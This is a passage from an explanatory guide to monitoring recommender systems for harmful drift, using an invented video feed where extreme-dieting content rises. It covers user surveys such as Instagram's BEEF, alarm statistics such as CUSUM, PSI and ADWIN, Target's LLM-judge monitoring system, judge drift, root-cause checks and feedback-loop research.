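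Age matters because a video may affect a 14-year-old differently from a 50-year-old. Language matters partly because a classifier trained mostly on English may miss dieting videos in Tamil, making their share look lower than it is. Slicing by country lets the company check whether a launch or a group of local creators accounts for the change. But slices only work for groups the company has thought of and can identify. If the 500,000 heavily exposed users are spread evenly over ages, languages and countries, every slice will show 4%, and the company can find them only by looking at the distribution across users.

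The company can also divide its users too finely. Six age groups, twenty languages and thirty countries make 3,600 combinations. At 1,140 labels each, the company would need about 4.1 million labels per period, and at the 5% significance level about 180 combinations would appear to have changed by chance. A sensible compromise is to track each age group, language and country separately, and to track a combination only when there is a specific reason to, as with teenage users in a newly opened country.

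### Rule-breaking content and bad experiences

Even a complete count of dieting videos measures only exposure to a category the company has defined. Social media companies often measure harm similarly, by estimating the prevalence of content that breaks their rules. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user protection until 2015 and later advised Instagram, argues that this overlooks most of what distresses people. In his Senate evidence, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he says that well over 90% of the problems people reported to Facebook did not technically break its rules. Half of the cases teenagers described as most intense involved content that looked harmless to an outsider.

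Counting complaints is no substitute for counting bad experiences, because users may report only a small share of them. Bejar told Meta's executives in 2021 that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience in a given week, that 1% of those users reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it removed. On his figures, out of 100,000 users, 51,000 would have a bad experience, 510 would report it and about 10 would get the content removed.

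Instagram asked users directly about their experiences in its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, which ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021. The survey went to almost 240,000 users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Instagram (2024) explains the method in internal slides that became public as a court exhibit. Each person answered questions about five issues chosen at random from 22, saying whether each had happened in the last seven days, earlier or never. People who reported recent problems then answered follow-up questions about one of them, such as where in the app it happened and how long the feeling lasted.

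The company also surveyed a holdout, a random group of users whom it had kept off recent changes. Comparing their answers with everyone else's allowed it to link differences to the changes, which an ordinary survey could not have done. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users who had the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, but more likely to report worry about how Instagram used their data.

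Of the respondents, 51.6% reported at least one recent issue. The 22 issues included complaints such as too many adverts, app crashes and lost passwords, so this figure isn't a measure of harm, though it is often quoted as one. It also covers only the five issues each person was asked about, so it doesn't show how many people had any of the 22. The results for particular groups are more useful here, because an average over all teenagers would hide the differences between girls and boys. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys. Boys were more likely to say they had been bullied (14.4%, compared with 8.6% of girls).

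Some of these problems have little to do with recommendations. Of the people who reported unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said the advances happened in direct messages. A company monitoring its recommender therefore has to ask users where each experience occurred and analyse those in the feed separately.

In a survey described in court papers, almost one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity they did not want to see, and about 8% said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to (Reuters, *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram report seeing unwanted nude*). Meta disputes how much the survey can prove. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said under questioning that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", and a Meta spokesman said the nudity figure came from what users said, not from a review of posts.

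This objection has some merit, because people forget, interpret questions differently and may place an older event in the last seven days. According to Bejar, Meta's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances, and later revised the figure to 13%. Age was the last question in the survey, and only 67.5% of respondents got that far. These weaknesses are a reason to treat the exact level with caution, but not to discard the survey. If the wording and method stay the same, many of the errors will be similar from one round to the next, so a change can still be informative.

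Meta's spokesman also called the idea of a conflict between surveys and prevalence absurd and said the company acts on both, according to a Wall Street Journal report that afridaynews (2023) reposted as *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens*. Bejar's complaint is mainly about which measure managers had to improve. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he testified, at the trial of a case brought by American states, that Meta had repeatedly put growth ahead of the risks found in its surveys. Meta's lawyer said the company had tried to address those risks, NPR also reported. A week later Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to end the case, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

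An outside survey doesn't depend on a company publishing its own results. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, follows a nationally representative panel of 1,965 American adults. Every few months, panel members report whether, on each service in the past 28 days, they had an experience that affected them negatively, saw something they considered bad for the world, learned something useful or felt a meaningful connection. In the round that ended in January 2025, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users had seen content they considered bad for the world, according to Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*.

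The panel makes it possible to compare services, but it is too small to detect modest changes. Motyl reports that the share of Instagram users who learned something useful rose by 3.7%, which is less than the 4.0% margin of error. Reddit reached 15.5% of adults, or roughly 305 people in a panel of this size, so a serious problem affecting 5% of them would involve about 15 people. The panel also excludes teenagers.

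News events also affect the answers. psychoftech's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* found that 26.75% of American adults reported a negative experience on at least one service, down from about a third a year earlier. It warned that some groups, such as teenage girls, might still be doing worse. Many complaints about the neighbourhood app Nextdoor concerned crimes near people's homes, which the app had reported but not caused. Nextdoor and Pinterest asked for the findings and used them to improve their services.

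Surveys are too slow to be the invented feed's main alarm. Instagram finished cleaning the data from its 2021 survey on 6 September, two months after the last answers came in. Surveys are better for checking whether the faster measures count the right things. Every three months, the invented company could ask a random sample of users whether videos on the feed had made them feel worse about their bodies or their eating in the past seven days, sampling more heavily from users whose dieting share exceeds 20%. If the answers get worse while the measured share stays at 2%, the written definition probably misses some of the videos that make users feel worse.

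## Setting alarms that catch sudden and slow change

After choosing its measures, the company has to decide how large a change should prompt an investigation. On the invented feed, the dieting share could double overnight because of a faulty release, or rise slowly over two months as the model learns. A rule that catches the overnight jump on the first day can miss the slow rise entirely, so most services need more than one rule.

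### Comparing two periods

The simplest rule compares a recent period with an earlier one. Engineers take the difference between the two shares and divide it by the difference that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the earlier and recent shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labelled views used to calculate them, and p is the share over both periods combined. Teams commonly raise an alarm when z exceeds 3, meaning that the difference is more than three standard deviations.

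Suppose raters label 1,000 random views from the invented feed each day, and the earlier period is long enough that its own error is negligible. At a true share of 2%, the daily figure has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, so the alarm goes off above about 3.3%. If the share jumps to 4%, the alarm has roughly an 85% chance of going off on the first day. If the share settles at 2.5% instead, the chance is about 5% a day, so the alarm would take around three weeks on average to go off.

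### The cumulative sum test

That wait is long because the rule judges each day separately. Lecture slides by Bourazas, of the University of the Aegean, explain that this works for large, abrupt shifts but throws away useful information from the recent past. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps that information. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published it in 1954 as a method of quality control. It uses a running total S:

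Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Each day, engineers take the measured share xₜ, subtract the reference μ₀ and a small allowance k, and add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit h. Engineers usually set k to half the smallest shift worth catching. To catch a rise from 2% to 2.5%, the invented company would set k at 0.25 percentage points and might set h at 2.2 percentage points, about five daily standard deviations.

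| Day | Measured share | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6% | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2.9% | +0.65 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.3% | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.7% | +0.45 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2.4% | +0.15 | 1.65 |
| 7 | 2.9% | +0.65 | 2.30: alarm |

None of these days would have triggered the 3.3% rule. When the true share is 2.5%, the CUSUM total grows by 0.25 points a day on average and passes the limit after about nine days, compared with three weeks for the 3.3% rule. CUSUM gains this speed without frequent false alarms, since either rule would give less than one a year at a steady 2% share. It isn't faster for a jump to 4%, which it would typically take two days to detect.

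### The population stability index

Some teams want one number for the whole mix of content. The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, compares the shares of several groups:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of group j in the reference period and pⱼ is its share now. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis a customary reading in which a value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial change.

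Applied to the invented feed, this reading fails badly:

| Group | Before | After | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other videos | 90% | 88% | 0.0004 |
| Ordinary food and fitness | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| Extreme dieting | 2% | 4% | 0.0139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0143 |

Extreme dieting's share of views has doubled, but the index is only about a seventh of 0.1, the lowest customary limit. If the extra views kept coming from the largest group, the dieting share would have to reach about 8.5% before the index passed that limit. The formula multiplies each group's relative change by its absolute change, so a rare group can grow to several times its size without raising the index much.

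The customary limits have no statistical basis, as Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out. How much the index varies by chance depends on the number of groups and the size of the samples. Building on work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, Ba gives a limit that accounts for both:

limit = (1/n + 1/m) × c

Here n and m are the sample sizes, and c comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how far counts stray by chance. For three groups and a 5% risk of false alarm, c is 5.99. With 1,140 labelled views in each period, the limit is 0.0105, and the doubling exceeds it. For ten groups, the limit is 0.338 with 100 observations per period and 0.034 with 1,000, so a fixed limit of 0.1 would be far too low for the smaller samples and too high for the larger ones.

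Ba also warns against treating the reference as exact when it is a sample of the same size as the new one. In simulations with five groups, doing so raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

Ba's limit can flag changes too small to matter. If a classifier labels a million views in each period, the limit falls to 0.000012, and a rise from 2% to 2.06% sets off the alarm, even though the invented specification would permit it. When the sample is too small to detect a change that matters, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Ba suggests ignoring a negative result if the test had less than an 80% chance of finding the smallest change worth acting on.

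The index is still useful when a jump changes many groups at once, such as after a launch in a new country. Engineers should then look at each group's contribution, which Ba recommends reporting with every alarm. In the dieting example, one group accounts for 97% of the total. The index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the periods, as would happen when a new video format is introduced.

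### Letting the data set the window

The methods above require engineers to choose a time scale or the size of the shift in advance. In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proposed ADWIN, which keeps a window of past observations and adjusts its length to the rate of change in the data. ADWIN tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest observations and tries again. If no split shows such a difference, the window keeps growing.

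In its simplest form, the threshold for a window of n observations, with n₀ in the older part and n₁ in the newer, is

ε = √[ln(4n / δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The logarithm makes the threshold stricter as the window grows, because a longer window can be cut in more places and each cut is another chance of a false alarm.

This strictness means the method needs a lot of data. With δ at 5%, the invented service would need about 39,000 labelled views in each part to detect a doubling from 2% to 4%. A refined formula that accounts for the low variance of rare events reduces this to about 5,400. A classifier could label that many views within minutes, but raters could not.

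ADWIN can catch slow changes because its window may reach back months. But after an alarm, it drops the old observations and uses the new level as its baseline. If the dieting share climbed in five steps, engineers might get five alarms, each for a modest change from the previous level. To see the whole rise, they would need to save the average at each alarm.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
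| Comparison of two periods | Jumps | Slow change affects both periods |
| Population stability index | Jumps that reshuffle many groups | Rare or empty groups |
| CUSUM | Small lasting shifts, and slow change if the reference stays fixed | Someone must choose the reference and the shift to look for |
| ADWIN | Jumps, and slow change of unknown speed | It needs many observations and drops the old level |

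### False alarms

Three standard deviations sounds strict. If a measure follows the normal bell curve and nothing has changed, it strays that far in either direction with a probability of 0.0027, or once in about 370 checks, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. But suppose the invented company checks 200 measures every hour:

200 × 24 × 0.0027 ≈ 13 false alarms a day

There are two separate problems here, since the company checks many measures at once and also checks each one again and again.

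With K independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single round is 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ, where α is the risk of a false alarm for each measure. For 200 measures with alarms set at three standard deviations, this chance is 42% every hour. The Bonferroni correction, the crudest remedy, divides the accepted risk by the number of measures. Keeping the risk for the whole round at 5% would mean testing each measure at 0.025%, which would miss many real changes.

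Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. Engineers calculate a p-value for each measure, the probability of a change at least that large if only chance were at work. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / K) × α

Teams that track many measures can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to decide which to investigate. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each a limit, which is its rank times the chosen level divided by the number of measures. They find the last p-value within its limit, then investigate that measure and all those ranked before it. For example, if the five smallest of 200 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.003, their limits at a 5% level are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and 0.00125. The team would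 investigate the first four measures, provided no later p-value is within its limit. Bonferroni's correction would select only the first.

Neither correction deals with repetition. When nothing has changed, each round still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so hourly testing gives a false alarm in more than one round a day on average. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect of repeated testing, using scores from an LLM judge. A common test compared recent scores with a baseline at the 5% level and ran again after every new observation. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of the 60 runs that did contain a change, it gave an alarm before the change happened.

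Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and, before each observation, bets part of it that the score will differ from the reference in a given direction. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Engineers can set the alarm at 20 and check the stake after every observation, and the risk of a false alarm stays at most 5% however long they watch. To keep the same overall risk across 200 measures, they would raise the alarm threshold for each to 4,000.

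In Li's tests, this method gave false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams and caught a subtle change in nearly every run. A version of CUSUM that Li tuned to a similar false-alarm rate caught the same change in only 8% of runs, although it did better on a second dataset. On a real feed, the guarantee depends on how well the reference represents normal behaviour. If people watch more dieting videos late at night, the program will win bets every evening unless engineers correct for the time of day.

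A company can use better statistics and also run fewer checks. The 13 false alarms a day come from treating 200 measures as equally urgent. The invented company could check the dieting share and a few other measures of behaviour often, and review most input measures once a day or only when looking for a cause. It could also assign severity levels so that minor alarms do not wake anybody.

### Target's monitoring system

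There are few detailed accounts of live recommenders with alarms that check the recommendations themselves. One of the fullest comes from the American retailer Target. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run for more than six months on the company's product recommendations, searches and offers.

Every four hours, MOSS samples products, favouring those with heavy traffic, and collects the items that Target recommends beside them. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, receives the product titles and a description of the recommendation's purpose, such as suggesting a substitute. It scores each pair from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or less triggers an alert, and the model then uses a second prompt to sort the failure into a category, such as a wrong product type. One run scored 1,773 pairs and flagged 28.4% of them, or about 500.

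To test the judge, two experts labelled 498 recommendations without seeing its scores. They agreed on 85% of them, and a third expert settled the rest. The table covers the roughly 420 recommendations for which Target could also calculate an older measure, based on the product catalogue and on which products shoppers view or buy together. AUC, used earlier for predicted clicks, here measures how reliably a method rates bad recommendations below good ones.

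| Method | Flags that were correct | Bad recommendations found | Good ones wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, original prompt | 57% | 75% | 13% | 87% |
| o3, prompt now in use | 53% | 58% | 12% | 83% |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 53% | 77% | 15% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, original prompt | 57% | 71% | 12% | 86% |
| Target's older measure | 46% | 64% | 17% | 79% |

The prompt now in use misses about four in ten bad recommendations, more than the older measure does. Target chose it because it gives fewer alerts, returns answers that software can read more reliably, and makes fewer mistakes on the most common type of recommendation. Missing individual cases matters less for a system that samples products every four hours than for a filter, because a widespread fault gives many more chances to detect it. The same judge did better on 466 search results, where it found 91% of the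 bad ones and 76% of its flags were correct.

Experts also reviewed 116 alerts and judged 98 (84.5%) worth acting on. This result is encouraging, but it applies to alerts from the original prompt with a stricter cut-off of 2, and it includes borderline cases that deserved a look. Only 65 of the 116 alerts (56%) met the strict definition of a bad recommendation.

MOSS helped staff find two faults. The first was an error in the statistics behind some related-item recommendations. It affected slow-selling products in a few categories, which made up too little of the traffic for the error to show clearly in overall clicks or sales. The second was in the choice of items to fill empty places in a list. For a children's board book, the system recommended other books from the same series, but filled the remaining places with items that included an adult horror paperback and a romance novel.

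For the second fault, the team compared the old method with a new one on the same 99 products. The share of recommendations that triggered an alert fell from 41.6% to 9.8%, and the average score rose from 4.68 to 6.93. The new method also returned fewer recommendations, 348 compared with 995. Nesen and colleagues regard this as part of the design, but a system that offers three or four items per product instead of ten can leave out its weakest recommendations, so part of the improvement may come from showing fewer items. The team ran the comparison offline and used the same judge that had raised the alerts, so it doesn't measure whether shoppers were better served.

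### How a slow decline escapes

MOSS also runs two checks for drift, separately for each type of recommendation. They use the average score and the alert rate, which is the share of pairs that score 3 or less.

| Check | Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | This run with the past 7 days | Score down 1.5 points, or alert rate up 15 percentage points | Down 2.5, or up 25 |
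| Gradual | Past 7 days with past 30 days | Score down 1.0 point, or alert rate up 10 percentage points | Down 2.0, or up 20 |

A sudden rise of 2 points in the score also triggers an alert, since it is more likely to come from bad data than from a real improvement. Neither check sends alerts until the history is at least three days old. Nesen and colleagues describe the thresholds as heuristics chosen by the operators. They haven't yet measured how quickly the checks detect problems or how often they give false alerts, and they don't describe any fault that the drift checks found.

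Simple arithmetic shows a gap in the gradual check. Suppose the average score falls by d points a day. The 7-day average is centred 3.5 days ago and the 30-day average 15 days ago, so the difference between them is always

(15 − 3.5) × d = 11.5d

If the score falls by 0.08 points a day, the difference stays at 0.92 for as long as the decline lasts, so it never reaches the 1.0-point warning. After 60 days the score has fallen by 4.8 points, for example from 8 to 3.2 on a 10-point scale. The check for abrupt change doesn't trigger either, because the latest run is only about 0.28 points below the 7-day average.

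The alert-rate check might fire, but only if the alert rate rises by about 0.87 percentage points a day. If the rate climbed evenly from 10% to 65% over those 60 days, the two averages would differ by 10.5 percentage points and staff would get a warning. The warning would come sooner if many scores slipped from 4 to 3 in the same week. If the same decline took 120 days at an even pace, the differences would be 0.46 points in the score and 5.3 percentage points in the alert rate, and neither check would fire.

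Lower thresholds would catch slower declines but produce more false alerts, and a slow enough decline would still go undetected at any threshold because the moving reference falls along with the score. With a fixed reference, the difference would grow every day that the score fell. If MOSS compared the 7-day average with the score at launch, the decline of 0.08 points a day would reach the 1.0-point warning after about 16 days.

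If the dieting share in the invented feed rises steadily from 2% to 4% over 60 days, the 7-day and 30-day averages never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. But with a fixed limit of 2.5%, the 7-day average sets off the alarm on about day 19.

CUSUM depends just as much on its reference. Suppose the share rises by 0.01 points a day. With the reference fixed at 2% and the settings used earlier, the running total would pass its limit around day 46, when the share is 2.46%, just below the ceiling. If engineers reset the reference every day to the 30-day average, the share would stay about 0.15 points above the reference. That is less than the allowance of 0.25, so the total would build up only by chance.

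A moving reference is still useful alongside the fixed one because it can reveal a sudden fault even when a measure has legitimately changed a lot since launch.

### When the judge drifts

A fixed reference works only if the company keeps measuring in the same way. Suppose an update to the classifier described earlier makes it wrongly flag 3% of harmless videos instead of 1%. The measured share jumps from 2.58% to 4.54%, even though the true share is still 2%. This is a larger rise than the original classifier would show if the true share doubled.

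An LLM judge is especially vulnerable to this problem because another company often runs the model and can replace it without notice. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the prompt they had tuned for o3, AUC fell from 84% to 53%, hardly better than guessing. Small changes to the judge's instructions can also affect its results.

Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have labelled. The current judge scores one of these items at regular intervals, and an anchor alarm tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A change in the recommender can't affect that gap, because the anchor items never change. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set waiting period after the main alarm, staff treat the judge as the cause. If only the main alarm goes off, they investigate the recommender.

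Li tried this with 200 anchors, one for every five items in the stream. When a newer Gemini model that scored slightly more generously replaced the judge, the anchor alarm detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on rated chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on text summaries. With only 50 anchors and a quarter as many checks, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Li also ran a harder test with a stricter prompt, which lowered scores and so made the product appear worse. With a long waiting period, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and all 120 on the summaries.

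These were simulated streams built from existing ratings, so they don't show how the method would perform on a live feed. The rule also identifies the judge as the cause when the judge and the recommender have both changed at once, as they had in half of those runs. Staff who have corrected the judge therefore need to check the recommender again before they dismiss the alarm.

The anchor set needs to be large enough to reveal the change in error rate that matters. On the invented feed, 100 harmless videos would be too few, because a rise in wrong flags from 1% to 3% would only change the count from one to three. Several hundred would give a clearer answer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also suggests comparing how the old and new judges rank the items in such a set, and running CUSUM on the judge's errors on it.

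Anchors can miss what *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift", in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the items it assesses have changed. New slang for fasting could cause this on the invented feed while the judge still scores every old anchor correctly. Detecting it requires a fresh human-labelled sample, like the weekly one that Kong and colleagues describe at Netflix.

When the Netflix judge falls below its threshold, its criteria are revised using the newly labelled examples. A person must approve the revision before it goes live, and the team keeps the old criteria in case it needs to return to them. The invented company should also run the old and new judges on the same week of videos and recalculate the 2% reference with the new one, because otherwise the change of judge may set off the next alarm.

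## Finding out whether the system, its users or the world changed

When the dieting alarm goes off, staff at the invented service know that the measured share has risen from 2% to 4%, but not whether the recommender changed, people's tastes changed or creators began uploading different videos. They need to find out, because going back to last month's model will do little if the rise comes from a launch in a new country.

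It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

| Step | What staff do | What they may find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurement | Recalculate both periods with the same definition and classifier, and look for gaps in the logs | The feed never changed |
| 2. Change logs | List the changes to code, settings and data just before the rise | An edited weight or a faulty release |
| 3. Slices | Compare countries, languages, app versions, new and existing users, and stages of the recommender | New users, a local trend, or the stage where the rise begins |
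| 4. Replay | Run stored requests through older models | A change in the model |
| 5. Frozen model | Compare the live feed with that of a random group whose model has stopped learning | How much of the rise comes from recent learning |
| 6. Experiment | Remove a suspected cause for a random group | Whether that cause matters |

The first three steps can take a few hours, while an experiment can take weeks. Staff can limit the spread of the videos before they finish the list.

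### Measurement and change logs

A faulty classifier or judge can produce a false rise, and so can missing records. Suppose the app stops recording half the views of all other videos but still records every dieting view. Dieting's share of recorded views becomes 20 million out of 510 million, or 3.9%, although people are watching what they watched before. Staff would notice this at once if they also checked the total number of recorded views.

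If the rise is real, the next step is to look for a change that someone made. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) lists code, settings and data as things that can change, and each can change where engineers prepare the inputs, train the model or serve its results. That gives nine places to look. A large company makes so many changes that one will nearly always precede an alarm, so timing alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if a release reached Europe on Monday and Asia on Thursday, and the dieting share rose in each region on the day the release arrived.

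One reason to check ordinary software before the model comes from *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), a review of 96 failures in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. The review drew on almost 15 years of experience with such pipelines. It sorted the failures by whether machine learning was the cause and whether the cause lay in distributing the work across many computers. Most of them, 60 by Huyen's count, had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the distributed system. Typical causes were scheduler errors and programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly.

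McGlohon, who also works at Google, cites the same review but gives a slightly different breakdown, in which 30% of failures were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Huyen counts 36 of the 96 failures, or 37.5%, as directly connected with machine learning. The figures may differ because some failures involved machine learning without being inherent to it.

Either version is a good reason to read the change logs early. Neither shows how likely each cause of a drift alarm is, because the review covers one pipeline at one company and includes only outages, which are failures that somebody noticed. It might have missed a slow rise in dieting videos.

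### Slices and stages

Suppose the change logs contain nothing suspicious, but the invented service has just opened in a new country. Existing users account for 90% of views and still have a dieting share of 2%, while the new users have a share of 22%:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%

The whole rise then comes from a change in the audience. Staff still have to explain the 22%, which could reflect local tastes or a model that has little data on the new users and shows them whatever is popular.

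Comparing app versions can expose a bug in the interface that, as Huyen notes, forces people to behave differently. If the newest version of the invented app hides the "not interested" button, people will reject fewer dieting videos, and the model will wrongly infer that they like those videos.

Staff can also compare a topic's share of videos at each stage of the recommender. Suppose dieting videos make up 2% of uploads and 2% of the candidates, as they did last month, but their share of the videos ranked high enough to be shown has doubled. The rise then began in the scoring. If their share of uploads has also doubled, the supply has changed, although creators may be uploading more dieting videos because the feed has been promoting them.

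### Replaying stored requests

*Nothing to Recommend It*, a talk by Underwood (2021), describes how an engineer at an invented online yarn shop investigates falling revenue and customer complaints about "weird" search results. She speaks to support, finance, the modelling team and the retail managers, and finds that the settings are stable, the model has trained on recent data and the servers are running without errors. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 customer queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. Warm weather has moved demand towards lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier of it has run out. The recommender can't suggest products the shop doesn't have, so it suggests odd ones.

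Underwood also uses the story as a warning about privacy, because the two engineers looked at customers' queries without safeguards. He recommends denying staff access to such data by default, anonymising it wherever possible, and having privacy experts review any emergency access afterwards.

Unlike the yarn shop, the invented video service can run both sets of requests through both the old and the current model. The percentages below are the shares of dieting videos each combination would show.

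| | Last month's requests | This month's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's model | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Current model | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The new requests add 0.5 points when the old model handles them, and the new model adds 1.2 points on the old requests. That accounts for 1.7 of the 2.0 points by which the share rose. The other 0.3 points appear only when the current model handles the current requests, perhaps because it has learned to favour a style of dieting video that did not exist a month ago. The two causes produce this part together, and any rule for dividing it between them is arbitrary.

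A replay is possible only if the company has kept the old models and the inputs and candidate videos for each request. Even then, staff learn what the old model would have shown but not how people would have reacted. Past clicks are a poor substitute for those reactions because, as in Yandex's offline tests, they cover only what an earlier system showed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that a test based on such data also favours models that resemble the one that produced the data.

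### How a feedback loop grows

Suppose the replay shows that the model has changed its behaviour, yet nobody edited anything. A feedback loop is then a likely explanation.

After each retraining, the invented feed gives dieting videos a share of views equal to their share of clicks in the previous round. People click on 6% of the dieting videos they see and 5% of the others. Out of 1 billion views, 20 million views of dieting videos produce 1.2 million clicks, and the other 980 million views produce 49 million. Dieting videos therefore receive 2.4% of clicks, and 2.4% of views in the next round.

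The odds of a dieting video, meaning its share divided by everything else's share, grow by the ratio of the click rates each time:

odds after n retrainings = (0.02 / 0.98) × (6 / 5)ⁿ

| Retrainings | Dieting share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 11.2% |
| 20 | 43.9% |

The click rates are the same in every row, so users' tastes haven't changed. The loop has turned a one-percentage-point preference into nearly half the feed.

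The initial difference may not reflect a preference. Huyen describes two songs ranked almost equally at first. People click more on the higher one because they see it first, and the system treats those clicks as evidence that it is better. Dieting videos could likewise have a 6% click rate because the feed tends to place them where people pay the most attention.

In real feeds, something usually slows this growth. People may tire of dieting videos, and diversity rules limit how many appear together. If only half of the invented feed followed clicks and the other half always contained 2% dieting videos, their share of the whole feed would settle at about 2.5%. With the same click rates, a small change in the design can therefore decide whether dieting videos increase slightly or fill most of the feed.

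To detect such loops, Huyen (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems Design*, suggests tracking the average popularity of recommended items, the share of recommendations that go to rarely watched items, and the model's accuracy for items at different levels of popularity. These measures can reveal that a feed is narrowing, but not that a loop is responsible, since a genuine hit would also change them.

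### What theory and simulations add

Chaney and colleagues tested whether a feedback loop could change people's behaviour while their preferences stayed fixed. They simulated communities of 100 users and added ten new items each round. Each user chose one item per round, based on a good but imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy it and on how high the recommender had ranked it. In one version, each algorithm trained once, after 50 rounds, and then made recommendations for 50 more. In the other, it trained after ten rounds and again in each of the following 90.

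To measure how alike users' choices had become, the researchers paired each user with the one the algorithm considered most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen, then compared the result with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the algorithm was trained only once, choices became slightly more alike, but the effect faded. With repeated training, every method except random selection made choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the effect grew with each cycle. In general, the users whose choices had converged most benefited least.

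Preferences can also change, and Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model this in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. A person's interest in an item at time t is μₜ, which can rise or fall each time the person sees the item. They call the process degenerate if the distance from the starting point, |μₜ − μ₀|, eventually exceeds any limit.

They proved that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item indefinitely. Roughly, a further rise in interest must always be possible above some level, and a further fall must always be possible below it. A recommender can slow the movement, but can prevent it only by limiting how many times it shows the item.

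In their simulations, a recommender repeatedly chose five items from 100. A click increased the user's interest in an item by a small amount that differed between items, and the absence of a click reduced it by the same amount. For some items the amount was negative, which reversed the effect. Under every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster drift than two standard methods that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little randomness to that recommender made the drift even faster, because it uncovered items whose appeal could grow quickly, but larger amounts slowed the drift.

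Jiang and colleagues found that the best protection was continual exploration combined with a steady supply of new items. The constant supply of new clips on a video feed may not be enough, because their theory applies to categories as well as single items. Extreme dieting remains the same category however many new clips creators upload.

The two models explain the same rise differently. In Chaney's simulation, people would return to their old choices if the recommender stopped influencing them, whereas in Jiang's their interests have changed. Both rely on invented users, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a real person's interest directly.

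More recent simulations use more realistic behaviour but reach similar conclusions. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop whose recommender is periodically retrained on purchases, and finds that with most recommenders, sales become concentrated on a small set of products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that when people follow recommendations at a fixed rate, each person's consumption becomes less varied over time with every recommender and dataset tested. Both papers note that evidence from live services is scarce because outsiders have limited access to the data and can observe it only briefly.

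### Evidence from a live service

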